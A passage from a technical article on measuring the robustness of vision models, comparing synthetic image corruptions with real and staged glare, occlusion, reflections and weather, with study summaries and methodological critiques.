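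MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the clean and corrupted images. A higher PSNR means a weaker corruption, and a drop of 10 decibels means MSE has grown tenfold.

Both the ImageNet-C software and ARNIQA, a package from research on image quality, include a corruption called Gaussian blur. On the same set of photographs, their average PSNRs were:

| Gaussian blur | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
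|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C software | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| ARNIQA | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

Level 3 in ARNIQA is about as strong as level 1 in the ImageNet-C software. ARNIQA's level 1 scores 50 decibels, the ceiling of the scale, so the image has not measurably changed. ImageNet-C is a stress test for models, whereas ARNIQA is meant for image-quality researchers, who want levels that people perceive as evenly spaced.

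Five of ARNIQA's 24 corruptions, including impulse noise, stayed at 50 decibels at all five severity levels. The software had barely changed the images, so a model would look robust to these corruptions even if it wasn't. Testers can catch this by measuring the corrupted images, or looking at a few, before they run the model.

Within one package, a higher severity level can also change the image less than a lower one. The saturation corruption in the ImageNet-C software measures 22.9 decibels at level 1, 20.8 at level 2 and 22.9 at level 3. Elastic stretching changes the image more at level 1 than at level 5. It also moves objects away from their labelled positions, so a detector that finds them in their new places scores lower.

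PSNR poorly predicts how much a corruption will harm a model. At level 5, brightening has a PSNR of 9.4 decibels and Gaussian noise 10.6, so brightening changes the pixels more, although it leaves most outlines intact. Becker and colleagues therefore use their measurements to describe corruptions, not to predict their effect. Such measurements are most useful for checking whether two versions of the same corruption are equally strong.

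The third package simulates faults in cameras, image processing and data cables. In tests on object detectors, these faults caused abrupt failures of a kind that the usual corruptions did not. Testing with ImageNet-C alone would miss these failures.

### What editing a finished image cannot reproduce

Corruption software starts from an image that has already lost information, even when its severities have been carefully measured. Suppose a sensor can record up to 1,000 units of light and stores anything brighter as 255. A white van sends it 1,200 units and the sky behind the van sends 4,000, so both are stored as the same white. If the camera halves its exposure, the van drops to 600 units and stands out against a sky that is still too bright to record. Software that halves the finished pixel values instead turns the van and sky the same grey. The test then counts the missed van as a model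 error, although a real camera would have shown it at the lower exposure.

An edited image can also make the test too easy. Pasting glare onto an image leaves the exposure unchanged, so the shadows stay clean. When a real camera shortens its exposure for a bright lamp, it records noisier shadows.

A further error arises because cameras compress brightness, so finished pixel values are not proportional to light. On a common encoding curve, with an exponent of 2.2, raising a pixel from 50 to 100 adds about 10% of the maximum light, while raising one from 200 to 250 adds about 37%. Flare adds a similar amount of light to neighbouring pixels, whatever their brightness. Software that adds the same number to each pixel value therefore adds too little light to the shadows, where flare hides the most. Converting the image back to proportional values first avoids this, but doesn't recover anything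 the sensor clipped.

### Effective robustness

Despite these faults, corruption scores would still be useful if they predicted how models perform on real images. To test this fairly, researchers have to separate robustness from general accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two models. One scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a harder one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but its score drops 14 points on the harder one, compared with 5 for the first model.

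Their solution is effective robustness, the accuracy a model achieves beyond what its clean accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder one. The function β gives the typical accuracy on the harder test for models with the same standard accuracy as f. Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 models with no special training for robustness. If β were 70% for the model that scored 80% and 78% for the one that scored 90%, the first model's effective robustness would be +5 points and the second's would be −2.

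Models with high effective robustness can be less accurate than other models. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points above the trend, but the ResNet-50 networks among them were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without such training. Testers choosing a model should therefore check both its effective robustness and its accuracy on the harder test.

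### Corruption scores and unedited photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on corrupted images and on seven sets of unedited ones. The unedited sets included ImageNetV2, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions. Others came from video and required a model to recognise the same object across a series of similar frames. Another, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The researchers call the changes in all seven sets natural, but none of the sets was designed to test fog or glare.

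Effective robustness on corrupted images, averaged over all corruptions, correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation coefficient was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. For example, training one ResNet-50 on heavily altered images raised its average accuracy under corruption from 42% to 58%, while its clean accuracy stayed at about 76%. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by 0.7 points.

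Correlations for single corruptions varied widely. In the table, the video column scores each model on its worst frame in each series.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video, worst frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

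Of the corruptions in the table, JPEG compression is the best predictor for video, but it is almost useless for ObjectNet. Models that did unusually well on synthetic fog tended to do worse than expected on video. Taori and colleagues found no corruption that correlated highly with all the natural changes. File format also affected the correlations. The table's single-corruption figures come from ImageNet-C's published files, which are lightly compressed. When the researchers applied brightness without saving the image first, its correlation with ImageNetV2 fell from 0.56 to 0.34.

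A corruption that predicts performance under real conditions well is not necessarily useful for training. Brightness had one of the highest correlations with ImageNetV2, but a network trained on brightened images still fell slightly below the trend on that dataset.

### Choosing a better set of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that how well a benchmark predicts robustness to natural shifts depends on which corruptions it includes. They measured how much training on one of 40 corruptions helped a network cope with another, and used the results to sort the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. Across 21 models, the drops in accuracy caused by two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both came from the same group and 0.10 when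 they came from different groups. A benchmark with five kinds of blur therefore provides little more information than a benchmark with one.

The researchers then built thousands of benchmarks by choosing corruptions at random. They compared each model's average drop in accuracy on these benchmarks with its drop on five sets of real images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a collection of sketches.

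| Corruptions in the benchmark | Groups represented | Average correlation with real images |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

Covering more groups, adding corruptions and balancing the groups all helped. With 12 corruptions and six groups, letting some groups dominate lowered the correlation from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. ImageNet-C and a companion benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich both scored lower on average than the best new selections, though both did better on ImageNetV2.

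These gains are consistent but modest. The share of the variation between models that a benchmark accounts for (the squared correlation) rises from 45% to 56%. All the figures come from the same 21 models, so a different selection might do better on another set. Variety and balance are still easy to provide, and a tester who wants to keep an existing benchmark can at least average within each group before averaging across groups.

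The study's measure of robustness, the plain drop in accuracy, is a weakness. Laugros and colleagues note that it allows a fair comparison only between models with similar clean accuracy. They state that their models meet this condition, but the models include ResNet-18 and a large ResNeXt network pretrained on Instagram photographs, which scored 69.8% and 84.2% on clean images in Taori and colleagues' tests.

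### Corruptions and real bad weather

Unlike the two earlier studies, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of bad weather. It took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from ordinary weather, and tested them on the Cityscapes validation set with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3. It also tested them on ACDC, a collection of similar street scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

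The models' average score under the corruptions correlated strongly with their score on ACDC, at 0.759. Each model's worst score under any corruption was a slightly better predictor. The researchers also compared individual corruptions with real conditions:

| Computed corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

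A matching name is not enough reason to trust a synthetic corruption as a substitute for the real condition. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though the two look quite different to a person, but synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog poorly. This may be because ImageNet-C draws fog as a random cloud pattern that doesn't depend on distance, though the study didn't test this. Synthetic frost was a better predictor for real fog, perhaps because it lays a partly transparent image over the whole scene. The low figure for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

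Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions can reliably stand in for real conditions when comparing models. However, they correlated the models' absolute scores without correcting for clean accuracy. Their models range from a 2015 design to networks from 2023, and a better network will usually score higher on every set of images. For example, three models with clean scores of 60, 70 and 80 could all lose 20 points under corruptions and 30 in real weather. Their corrupted and real scores would correlate perfectly, although no model was more robust than another.

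How much of the 0.759 correlation reflects general ability depends on two correlations that the study does not report, between clean scores and each kind of degraded score. If both were 0.85, controlling for clean scores with the standard partial correlation formula would cut 0.759 to 0.13. If both were 0.6, it would cut it only to 0.62. General ability can't explain everything, though, because it should have raised the correlations for fog and night as well. Publishing the clean scores beside the others would let anyone do the calculation.

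### Do the three studies conflict?

| Study | Task | Real images | Quantity compared | Main correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Classification | New photographs and video | Effective robustness | 0.24 (ImageNetV2) |
| Laugros and colleagues | Classification | New photographs and artwork | Drop in accuracy | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Segmentation | Night, fog, rain and snow | Absolute score | 0.76 |

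The findings are compatible, mostly because the studies measure different quantities. The clearest comparison is on ImageNetV2, which two of the studies used. Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.86 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for their average of corruptions. The two studies used different models and corruptions, and they also treated clean accuracy differently. Clean accuracy predicts ordinary models' ImageNetV2 scores almost perfectly. After Taori and colleagues removed its influence, most models differed by only a point or two, and corruption scores barely predicted those differences.

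How useful a corruption benchmark is depends on the decision. Someone choosing between finished models for a snowy city wants the one that will label the most pixels correctly, whatever the reason. Agnihotri and colleagues' results suggest that a corruption benchmark can help with that choice, though it may add little to a ranking by clean accuracy, which is easier to get. To judge whether a new training method has made a model more robust, a researcher needs to know its effective robustness, and the evidence that corruption benchmarks predict this is weak.

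A high correlation between synthetic and real scores is evidence that a benchmark ranks models correctly, but not that it predicts how often they fail in real conditions. The correlation would be just as high if every model scored 25 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow. None of the studies compared synthetic glare or reflections with real ones.

A team can run that comparison for its own site. It needs photographs of the same scenes with and without real glare, a copy of the clean photographs with computed glare added, and a collection of detectors to run on all three sets. The clean scores make it easy to correct for clean accuracy, but finding enough detectors is hard. With ten detectors, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89. With thirty, the interval narrows to about 0.31 to 0.79, provided they are not just versions of the same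 detector.

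## Staging glare, occlusion and reflections in front of a real camera

A test with a real lamp, obstacle or pane of glass includes the lens, the sensor and the exposure control, which computed corruptions bypass.

Results on simulated smoke may not hold in real smoke. The usual fog formula dims light only on its way from an object to the camera. Real smoke also dims light on its way from the lamps to the object, and it can scatter the same light several times. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *RealX3D*, filled sealed rooms with smoke and tested programs that build a 3D model of a scene from photographs. Four of the programs were designed for smoky or underwater scenes and had done well on synthetic data. In real smoke, two beat a standard program by at most about 1 decibel, and the other two did worse than the standard program.

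### Photographing a clean twin

Every staged picture needs a clean baseline taken from the same spot. The baseline also supplies the labels. For example, if someone marks a pedestrian in the clean picture, the mark is valid for the staged one as long as nothing has moved.

With a fixed camera, the tester clamps the camera down, marks the position of every stand on the floor with tape and triggers the shutter remotely. The tester should take a clean picture, then a degraded one, then another clean one. The two clean pictures should match except for noise. If they don't, something moved or the light drifted, and the tester can't attribute any effect smaller than that difference to the degradation.

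A moving camera has to repeat its path. Liu, Bao and colleagues put theirs on a motorised cart that moved slowly along curved rails and took a picture every second. After a clean run, the cart repeated the path with the degradation in place. The dataset has 2,407 pairs of clean and degraded pictures from 55 scenes in 15 rooms. The researchers worked out the camera's positions from the clean pictures because the standard software can't do so accurately from the degraded ones. They measured each room with a laser scanner, so their reference for depth doesn't depend on the camera. They staged most of the degradations but computed the motion blur by averaging 64 rendered views along a short path.

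A robot that steers itself won't follow the same path twice, so the tester can't match every picture from one run with a picture from another. They then need a reference that doesn't come from the images, such as a surveyed floor plan.

### Glare

To stage glare, the tester puts the target at the distance where the system must recognise it and places a lamp behind or beside it, pointing at the camera. The lamp needs a steady power supply because many mains lamps flicker, and a short exposure may catch either the bright or the dark part of the cycle. The tester measures the lux with the lamp on and off, holding a light meter at the lens and pointing it the same way as the camera. The tester should also record the angle between lamp and target, because the same lux interferes more with recognition when the lamp is right next to the target.

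Locking the exposure separates flare from automatic darkening, as in the bench test described earlier. But the lamp also lights up the room, which may help the system. Five pictures can separate most of these effects:

| Picture | Lamp | Exposure | Difference from the clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Automatic | None (this is the baseline) |
| 2 | On | Automatic | All effects together |
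| 3 | On | Locked at the setting of picture 1 | Saturation, scattered light and extra room light |
| 4 | On, with a small card shading the lens | Locked at the setting of picture 1 | Extra room light |
| 5 | Off | Locked at the setting of picture 2 | Darkening |

Picture 3 still mixes saturation with scattered light, but the tester can separate them using the raw readings. The tester can count the saturated pixels and see whether they cover the target. If the system misses a target that has no saturated pixels, saturation isn't hiding it. To measure scattered light, the tester places an open box lined with black velvet beside the target. Almost no light leaves the box, so if it looks brighter in picture 3 than in picture 4, the extra light was scattered inside the camera.

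Suppose a coat reads 300 units in picture 4 and the road behind it reads 200. In picture 3, the black box, the coat and the road each gain 400 units. The difference between the coat and the road is still 100, but it has fallen from 40% of their average to 15%. If automatic exposure then cuts the light to a quarter, the difference shrinks to 25 units. The sensor's electronic noise doesn't shrink with it and may hide the edge of the coat.

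A lamp is a poor substitute for the sun in some ways. Its light weakens with the square of the distance, so a robot that drives from 4 metres to 2 metres away receives four times the lux, whereas sunlight would stay the same. A lamp also needs an intensity of 270,000 candela to produce 30,000 lux at 3 metres, which takes a powerful spotlight with a narrow beam. A torch 30 centimetres from the lens needs only 2,700 candela, but it is far out of focus and its flare may look quite different from the sun's.

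In *Real-World Evaluation of Optical Flow with Varying Lighting Conditions*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Ge (2025) staged glare with a phone's flashlight. The thesis tested four optical flow programs, which estimate how far each pixel's content moves between two video frames. The camera was a second phone on a tripod in a living room at night. Ge changed only the light, so the true motion was zero everywhere and any motion a program estimated was an error. For glare, Ge moved the flashlight towards the edge of the view until flare rings appeared, while keeping the flashlight itself out of the picture. Other indoor scenes had moving shadows or lamps that changed in brightness, with 20 pairs of frames for each condition. Outdoor scenes at ten places had natural shadows, such as leaf shadows.

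The table gives the average error in pixels.

| Program | Glare | Moving shadows | Changing brightness | Outdoor shadows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.31 | 13.35 | 12.24 | 1.94 |
| GMFlow | 3.03 | 7.15 | 4.35 | 2.57 |
| SEA-RAFT | 0.26 | 4.09 | 6.84 | 1.53 |
| FlowDiffuser | 0.37 | 28.56 | 22.89 | 3.92 |

Glare barely affected three of the programs, while indoor shadows and changes in brightness caused large errors in all four. This doesn't show that glare is harmless to optical flow, because the lamp was outside the frame and the thesis gives no lux reading to compare with sunlight. The phone also set exposure, focus and white balance automatically, which may have caused some of the errors.

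Which program looks more robust also depends on the score. In moving shadows, GMFlow had about half RAFT's average error, but it was wrong by more than 3 pixels over 35% of the image, against 14% for RAFT. RAFT's average was higher because its errors, though confined to a smaller area, were much larger. Ge counts RAFT among the more robust programs, which is true when measured by the area it gets wrong, but not by its average error under moving shadows or changing brightness.

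Filming a still scene with a static camera is an easy way to get perfect labels, because no object moves and every label is zero. But zero is correct only if the tester wants to measure the motion of objects. Ge defines optical flow as the apparent motion of brightness patterns, which includes moving shadows. A program that always answered zero would also get a perfect score, so the tester needs a second test in which something moves by a known amount, such as a box on a motorised slide. The tester also needs some pairs of frames in steady light to show each program's ordinary error.

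### Occlusion by objects and by dirt

An object in the scene hides part of the target completely and leaves the rest untouched. The tester counts the target's pixels in the clean twin and how many of them the object covers. If a mannequin fills 8,000 pixels and a pallet covers 2,400 of them, the pallet hides 30% of the mannequin. This figure holds only for that camera position. A board halfway between the camera and the target hides an area twice as wide as itself, so a small error in the board's position noticeably changes the percentage.

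The object may also cast a shadow on the target. To check whether the shadow matters, the tester can slide the object aside until the camera can see all of the target, and move the lamp so that the shadow still falls on the target.

Liu, Bao and colleagues used some occluders that stood still during each exposure and changed position between pictures, and others that moved so fast that they left blurred streaks. Streaks have no clear edge, so they are hard to outline with standard software, and it is harder to say how much of the target they hide. An object that covers a pixel for 40% of the exposure blocks 40% of the light from behind it and adds some of its own.

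Dirt on the lens is far out of focus, so a speck dims a whole region of the picture rather than appearing as a sharp-edged spot. The amount of light lost depends on the size of the lens opening. By a rough estimate, a 1-millimetre speck blocks a quarter of the light entering a 2-millimetre opening, which is typical of a small robot camera, but less than 1% of the light entering the 12.5-millimetre opening of a large camera lens. Results with a dirty lens therefore don't carry over from one camera to another, even when the dirt is identical.

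Dirt is best applied to a removable clear plate rather than to the lens. The tester can photograph the plate against a white screen to measure how much of it the dirt covers. A clean plate in the same holder gives the baseline. Each plate needs testing with and without a lamp in view, because dirt scatters light as well as blocking it.

Cracked glass is an extreme case. In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2024) broke sheets of tempered glass with a small hammer and clamped them in front of a camera indoors. Even small scratches were visible in the pictures, and a heavily fractured sheet could blur almost the whole image. Outdoors, they put a small camera on a dashboard behind a coin-sized crack in the windscreen and filmed a car and a pedestrian crossing the view. YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, missed the car in most frames of the video and reported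 an object that wasn't there in almost every frame. It detected the pedestrian only occasionally, and sometimes labelled the person a surfboard.

In one frame, the crack raised the detector's confidence in a car from 0.75 to 0.92, perhaps because the crack added a clear edge. A rise in confidence therefore does not prove that the view is good. The outdoor trial used a single crack and gave no failure rate, so it shows only that such failures can happen.

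Prabhakar and colleagues then pasted photographs of real cracks onto stored street images. On one dataset, YOLOv8's average precision for pedestrians, a score that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, rose from 26% to 70%. They again suggest that cracks add helpful edges, but the rise may simply reflect which pedestrians were scored. They scored only the objects behind the crack, so if the clean score covers all pedestrians, including distant ones elsewhere in the image, the two scores are for different sets of people. Scoring the same pedestrians with and without the crack would avoid this problem.

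### Reflections in a glass plate

To stage a reflection, the tester places a sheet of clear glass in front of the lens. Liu, Bao and colleagues used a plate that transmits 92% of the light. They describe all their degradations with one formula, which for a reflection comes down to

I = T·J + A

where J is the light from the scene, T is the share that passes through the glass and A is the light that the glass adds. If the glass absorbs nothing, it reflects the remaining 8%, so A = 0.08·R, where R is the brightness of the reflected object.

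If a scene has a brightness of 1 and a reflected object, such as a sunlit window, is ten times as bright, the scene contributes 0.92 to the picture and the reflection adds 0.80. A detail in the scene keeps 92% of its difference from its surroundings, but the total brightness is now 1.72, so the contrast falls to 0.92/1.72, or about 53% of what it was.

| Reflected object compared with the scene | Contrast that remains |
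|---|---|
| Black | 100% |
| Equally bright | 92% |
| 10 times as bright | 53% |
| 100 times as bright | 10% |

The same plate can barely affect the picture or ruin it, depending on what it reflects, so its transmittance alone doesn't measure severity. *RealX3D* gives the transmittance of its plate but not the brightness of the reflected objects. Another laboratory therefore couldn't reproduce the severity.

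The table assumes an even reflection. A reflected window with a dark frame also adds false edges. In the example above, the brightness would differ by 0.80 units between the window and its frame. The difference between a real surface with a brightness of 1 and another half as bright is only 0.46 units through the glass, so the false edge is stronger.

A plate that faces the camera squarely reflects the camera and whatever stands behind it. The tester turns the plate by 45 degrees to reflect a chosen object at the side. Turning the plate also makes it reflect slightly more light, since ordinary glass reflects 8% head-on, about 9% at 45 degrees and about 15% at 60.

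A tester can measure the severity of a reflection and check the set-up by taking three pictures at the same locked exposure. The first, with black cloth over the reflected object, shows only the scene through the glass. The second, with black cloth over the scene, shows only the reflection. The third has no cloth. In raw readings, the first two should add up to the third once the tester has subtracted the sensor's reading in darkness from each. If they don't, something else has changed, such as stray light off the cloth. The first picture is also a better baseline than one taken without the glass, because it includes any dimming or blur that the glass causes.

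Liu, Bao and colleagues found reflections harder to remove than moving objects. When drawing scenes from new viewpoints, the best program for scenes with moving objects improved on the standard one by 6.5 decibels on those scenes, but by only 2.9 decibels on scenes with reflections. Part of the gap may be because reflections did less damage to begin with (the standard program scored 21.6 decibels with reflections and 19.8 with moving objects). The gap also has a physical cause, because another viewpoint may show what a passing object hid, while a reflection can lie faintly over the scene in many views. The programs built the reflections into the 3D model as false surfaces.

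The researchers also tested four neural networks that estimate the camera's position and the shape of the scene in one step. DepthAnything3 had the best position score on clean pictures, at 89.7 out of 100, but its average across all the degradations was 59.9. VGGT scored 86.1 on clean pictures and averaged 82.7 on degraded ones, so choosing between the two by their clean-picture scores would have meant picking the worse one for bad conditions. Blur harmed the position estimates most, while moving objects and reflections harmed the shape estimates most.

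### Reflective floors and glass walls

Some degradations are easier to find in existing buildings than to stage. For *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, Tsai (2026) drove a wheeled robot along a polished corridor, past glass walls and an automatic door, and over glossy tiles lit by a window. The robot's depth camera projects an infrared pattern and calculates distances from how the pattern appears in images from two sensors. Shiny surfaces redirect the pattern, leaving holes where the camera measures no distance and spikes where the distance is badly wrong. These errors fill the robot's map with obstacles that don't exist.

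| Glare | Depth holes | Depth spikes | False obstacle rate | Emergency stops per 10 m | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 100% |
| Mild | 18.5% | 9.4% | 16.8% | 2.35 | 81.5% |
| Severe | 45.2% | 27.6% | 43.2% | 6.84 | 28.6% |

The table shows how the failure develops because the study measured every stage from the sensor to the wheels. Tsai then added a small neural network that rates each depth reading and keeps unreliable ones out of the map. In severe glare, the share of successful runs rose from 28.6% to 91.4%.

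A robot that fails most of its runs in glare may complete only the easiest routes, which makes its average time look good. Tsai avoided this common bias by comparing times only on routes that the robot completed both with and without the filter. The robot took 85 seconds without the filter and 49 with it.

The map scores are less complete. Tsai reports how many false obstacles the map contains and how much free space it preserves. A filter that deletes readings will tend to improve both scores even if it also deletes real walls, which is a particular risk with glass. Tsai acknowledges that the filter may miss obstacles near large mirrors or glass fronts and suggests that the robot slow down there, but does not report the share of truly occupied map cells that the robot marks as free. *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026), a related paper,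 defines this score, and any test of a glare filter should include it.

Tsai's glare levels have names but no measured values, and a light meter would not have helped much with this camera. Lux measures light as the human eye responds to it, so it excludes infrared. Sunlight contains a lot of infrared and a white LED lamp almost none. On the sunlit tiles, where infrared from the window saturated the sensor, the unfiltered robot succeeded in 15.5% of its runs. An LED lamp of the same lux would probably have interfered far less. For such cameras, the share of pixels with no depth reading is a better measure of glare severity.

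### A legged robot that can ignore its camera

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, compared staged and computed degradations on the same four-legged robot with a depth camera. They trained the robot to estimate whether its depth images are reliable. If it estimates that they aren't, it blocks them and walks using its joint and balance sensors.

The researchers covered the real robot's camera, shone a flashlight into it or waved a mirror in front of it. They also corrupted the depth images in software with motion blur, random noise or a complete blackout. They tested each degradation on flat ground and on stairs, at commanded speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1 metre per second, with five trials of each combination.

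| Degradation | Type | Failures on flat ground | Failures on stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered camera | Staged | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Flashlight | Staged | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Waving mirror | Staged | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Motion blur | Computed | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Blackout | Computed | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Noise | Computed | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The main text of the paper puts the remaining failures down to motion blur, but its detailed results also include the two staged ones.

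Nobody matched the severity of the computed and staged degradations, and two of the three computed ones caused no failures, so the results don't show that computed degradations are harder. A more likely explanation is that the robot copes best with images that are obviously bad. It trained on blackouts and noise, and a covered camera looks much like a blackout. The blur mixed each depth image with earlier ones, so the result may have looked like a normal staircase in slightly the wrong place. In simulation, the robot's check missed 3% of corrupted images of the kinds it had trained on and 24% of kinds that were new to it. The paper doesn't report how often the check caught the blur on the real robot, which would settle whether this explanation is right.

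The trials also provide little evidence of how well the robot sees in glare, since its success mostly didn't depend on seeing. The commanded speed was zero in a third of them. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%.

### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, tested real cars on a road. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin moving across a crosswalk at night. Street lighting at the crosswalk averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux, measured 1.5 metres above the ground. The mannequin wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips at the joints and along the limbs.

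Some reflective clothing made the mannequin harder for two of the cars to detect, even though reflective clothing makes people easier for human drivers to see.

| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that ended in a collision | 84% of 55 | 88% of 59 | 2% of 53 |
| Average speed reduction | 22% | 41% | 98% |
| Speed reduction, reflective jacket | None | 53 to 62% | 100% |
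| Speed reduction, reflective strips | None | None | 100% in all but one trial |

The Honda slowed for a mannequin in plain black when there was some street lighting, and the Mazda slowed even without it. Adding strips to the same black clothes stopped both cars from reacting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have seen separate bright pieces instead of a human figure, but they did not test this. Testing a mannequin with matt white strips in the same places would help show whether the pattern or the brightness caused the failures. The Subaru's results show that a production car can detect a mannequin in such clothing, so the other two cars did not fail because of a physical limit.

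These collision rates apply to the chosen mix of clothing and lighting, not to roads in general. They also don't account for impact speed, which matters a great deal to a pedestrian. The Mazda hit the mannequin slightly more often than the Honda but usually at a lower speed.

Roadside workers usually wear their reflective strips on bright fluorescent clothing, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether this would help. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report from the American motoring association AAA, tested such clothing on a robotic pedestrian. The study used four cars travelling at 25 miles per hour, according to a summary in AASHTO Journal, *AAA*. By day the clothing did no harm, and the cars avoided 95% of collisions. At night the effect varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. A braking test with one standard mannequin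 in one set of clothes would not have shown this variation.

### Where staged tests mislead

Most staged tests cover very few scenes. Ge's indoor recordings all come from one corner of a living room, and the outdoor broken-glass trial used one crack. *RealX3D* has 271 picture pairs with reflections, but they come from eight scenes, and neighbouring pictures along a rail look nearly the same. Results from them are therefore much less certain than if each pair showed a different place. A tester with limited time learns more by adding a new room than by taking another hundred pictures of the same one.

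Staging also has unintended effects. Someone who waves a mirror in front of a robot may cast a shadow on the stairs, and a mirror on a table is an obstacle as well as a reflector. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), a simulation study of robot arms, controlled for this by replacing the mirrors with dull panels of the same shape. Similar controls are easy to make for most staged tests. Testers can leave a lamp on its stand but switch it off, or wave a piece of grey card instead of a mirror.

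The hardest weakness to fix is that people stage the conditions that are easiest to produce. Low sun on a wet road or dust blowing across a motorway is hard to produce on demand, so testers use a flashlight, a hand over the lens or a mirror instead. Yet glare and airborne dust are among the conditions in NHTSA's Tesla investigation. Easy degradations also tend to be crude. A hand over the lens blocks the whole view, which a system can readily notice, as the legged robot did. Partial degradations, such as a thin film of dirt or a faint reflection, may be more dangerous because the image still looks usable. The tester should therefore state which conditions on the site's list the staged test leaves out.

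If a staged test is always the same, manufacturers can tune their systems to it. Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP told Auto Express, a British car magazine, that some had done so, at the expense of performance on real roads. Euro NCAP's assessment for 2026 adds "robustness layers", which vary the standard scenarios. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes conditions for obstructed views and for glare in frontal-collision tests. A smaller team can vary its own tests by fixing a range of lamp positions, brightnesses and clothing in advance, then drawing the settings at random on the day of the test.

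## Rephotographing known images under controlled light

A staged test needs someone to build, light and label each scene. Rephotographing known images saves most of that work because they already have labels, and it still uses a real camera. A computer can run the camera and lights, so the tester can repeat the same shots for thousands of images. The images can be shown as prints, on a monitor or, in some tests of wearable cameras, on a phone screen.

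*Real5-OmniDocBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains five versions of each of 1,355 labelled document pages: a scan, a bent or crumpled print, a photograph of a screen, a photograph in poor light and a photograph taken at an angle. All five share the same labels, so a tester can see which condition causes a model's errors. PP-StructureV3, a conventional document-reading tool, scored 84.7 out of 100 on scans, 73.4 in poor light and 38.0 at an angle. Gemini 3 Pro, a general vision-language model, scored about 89 in all five conditions.

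The researchers ran several models on every photograph, checked the ones that every model failed on, and retook any that were unreadable. This removes accidents such as badly focused shots. Such accidents also happen when people photograph documents in ordinary use, so the models would probably score somewhat lower there. Most of the researchers work at Baidu, and Baidu's model ranked first.

### A darkroom with a television

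The best-known recapture tests of image classifiers come from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, by Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) at Seoul National University. The group built ES-Studio, a darkroom measuring 1.5 by 1.5 by 2 metres. A camera stood 1 metre from a 55-inch television, with two ceiling lamps halfway between them. A computer changed the picture, the lamps and three camera settings: ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal), shutter speed (how long it collects light) and aperture (the size of the lens opening).

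ImageNet-ES is a dataset of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The researchers set half the pictures aside for testing and photographed each picture with the lamps on and off. Under each lighting condition, the camera took five shots with auto exposure, choosing its own settings. It also took 27 shots of each test picture and 64 of each of the others, using fixed combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture.

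In the 2024 tests, ResNet-50 recognised 86.3% of the original pictures. It recognised 80.1% of the recaptured ones at the best manual setting, but only 32.2% with auto exposure. The small network EfficientNet-B0 reached 83.8% at its own best setting, while OpenCLIP-h, which is about 120 times larger, reached 79.1% with auto exposure. Baek and colleagues concluded that auto exposure suits human viewers better than models, and that researchers may have put too much effort into models and too little into capturing good images.

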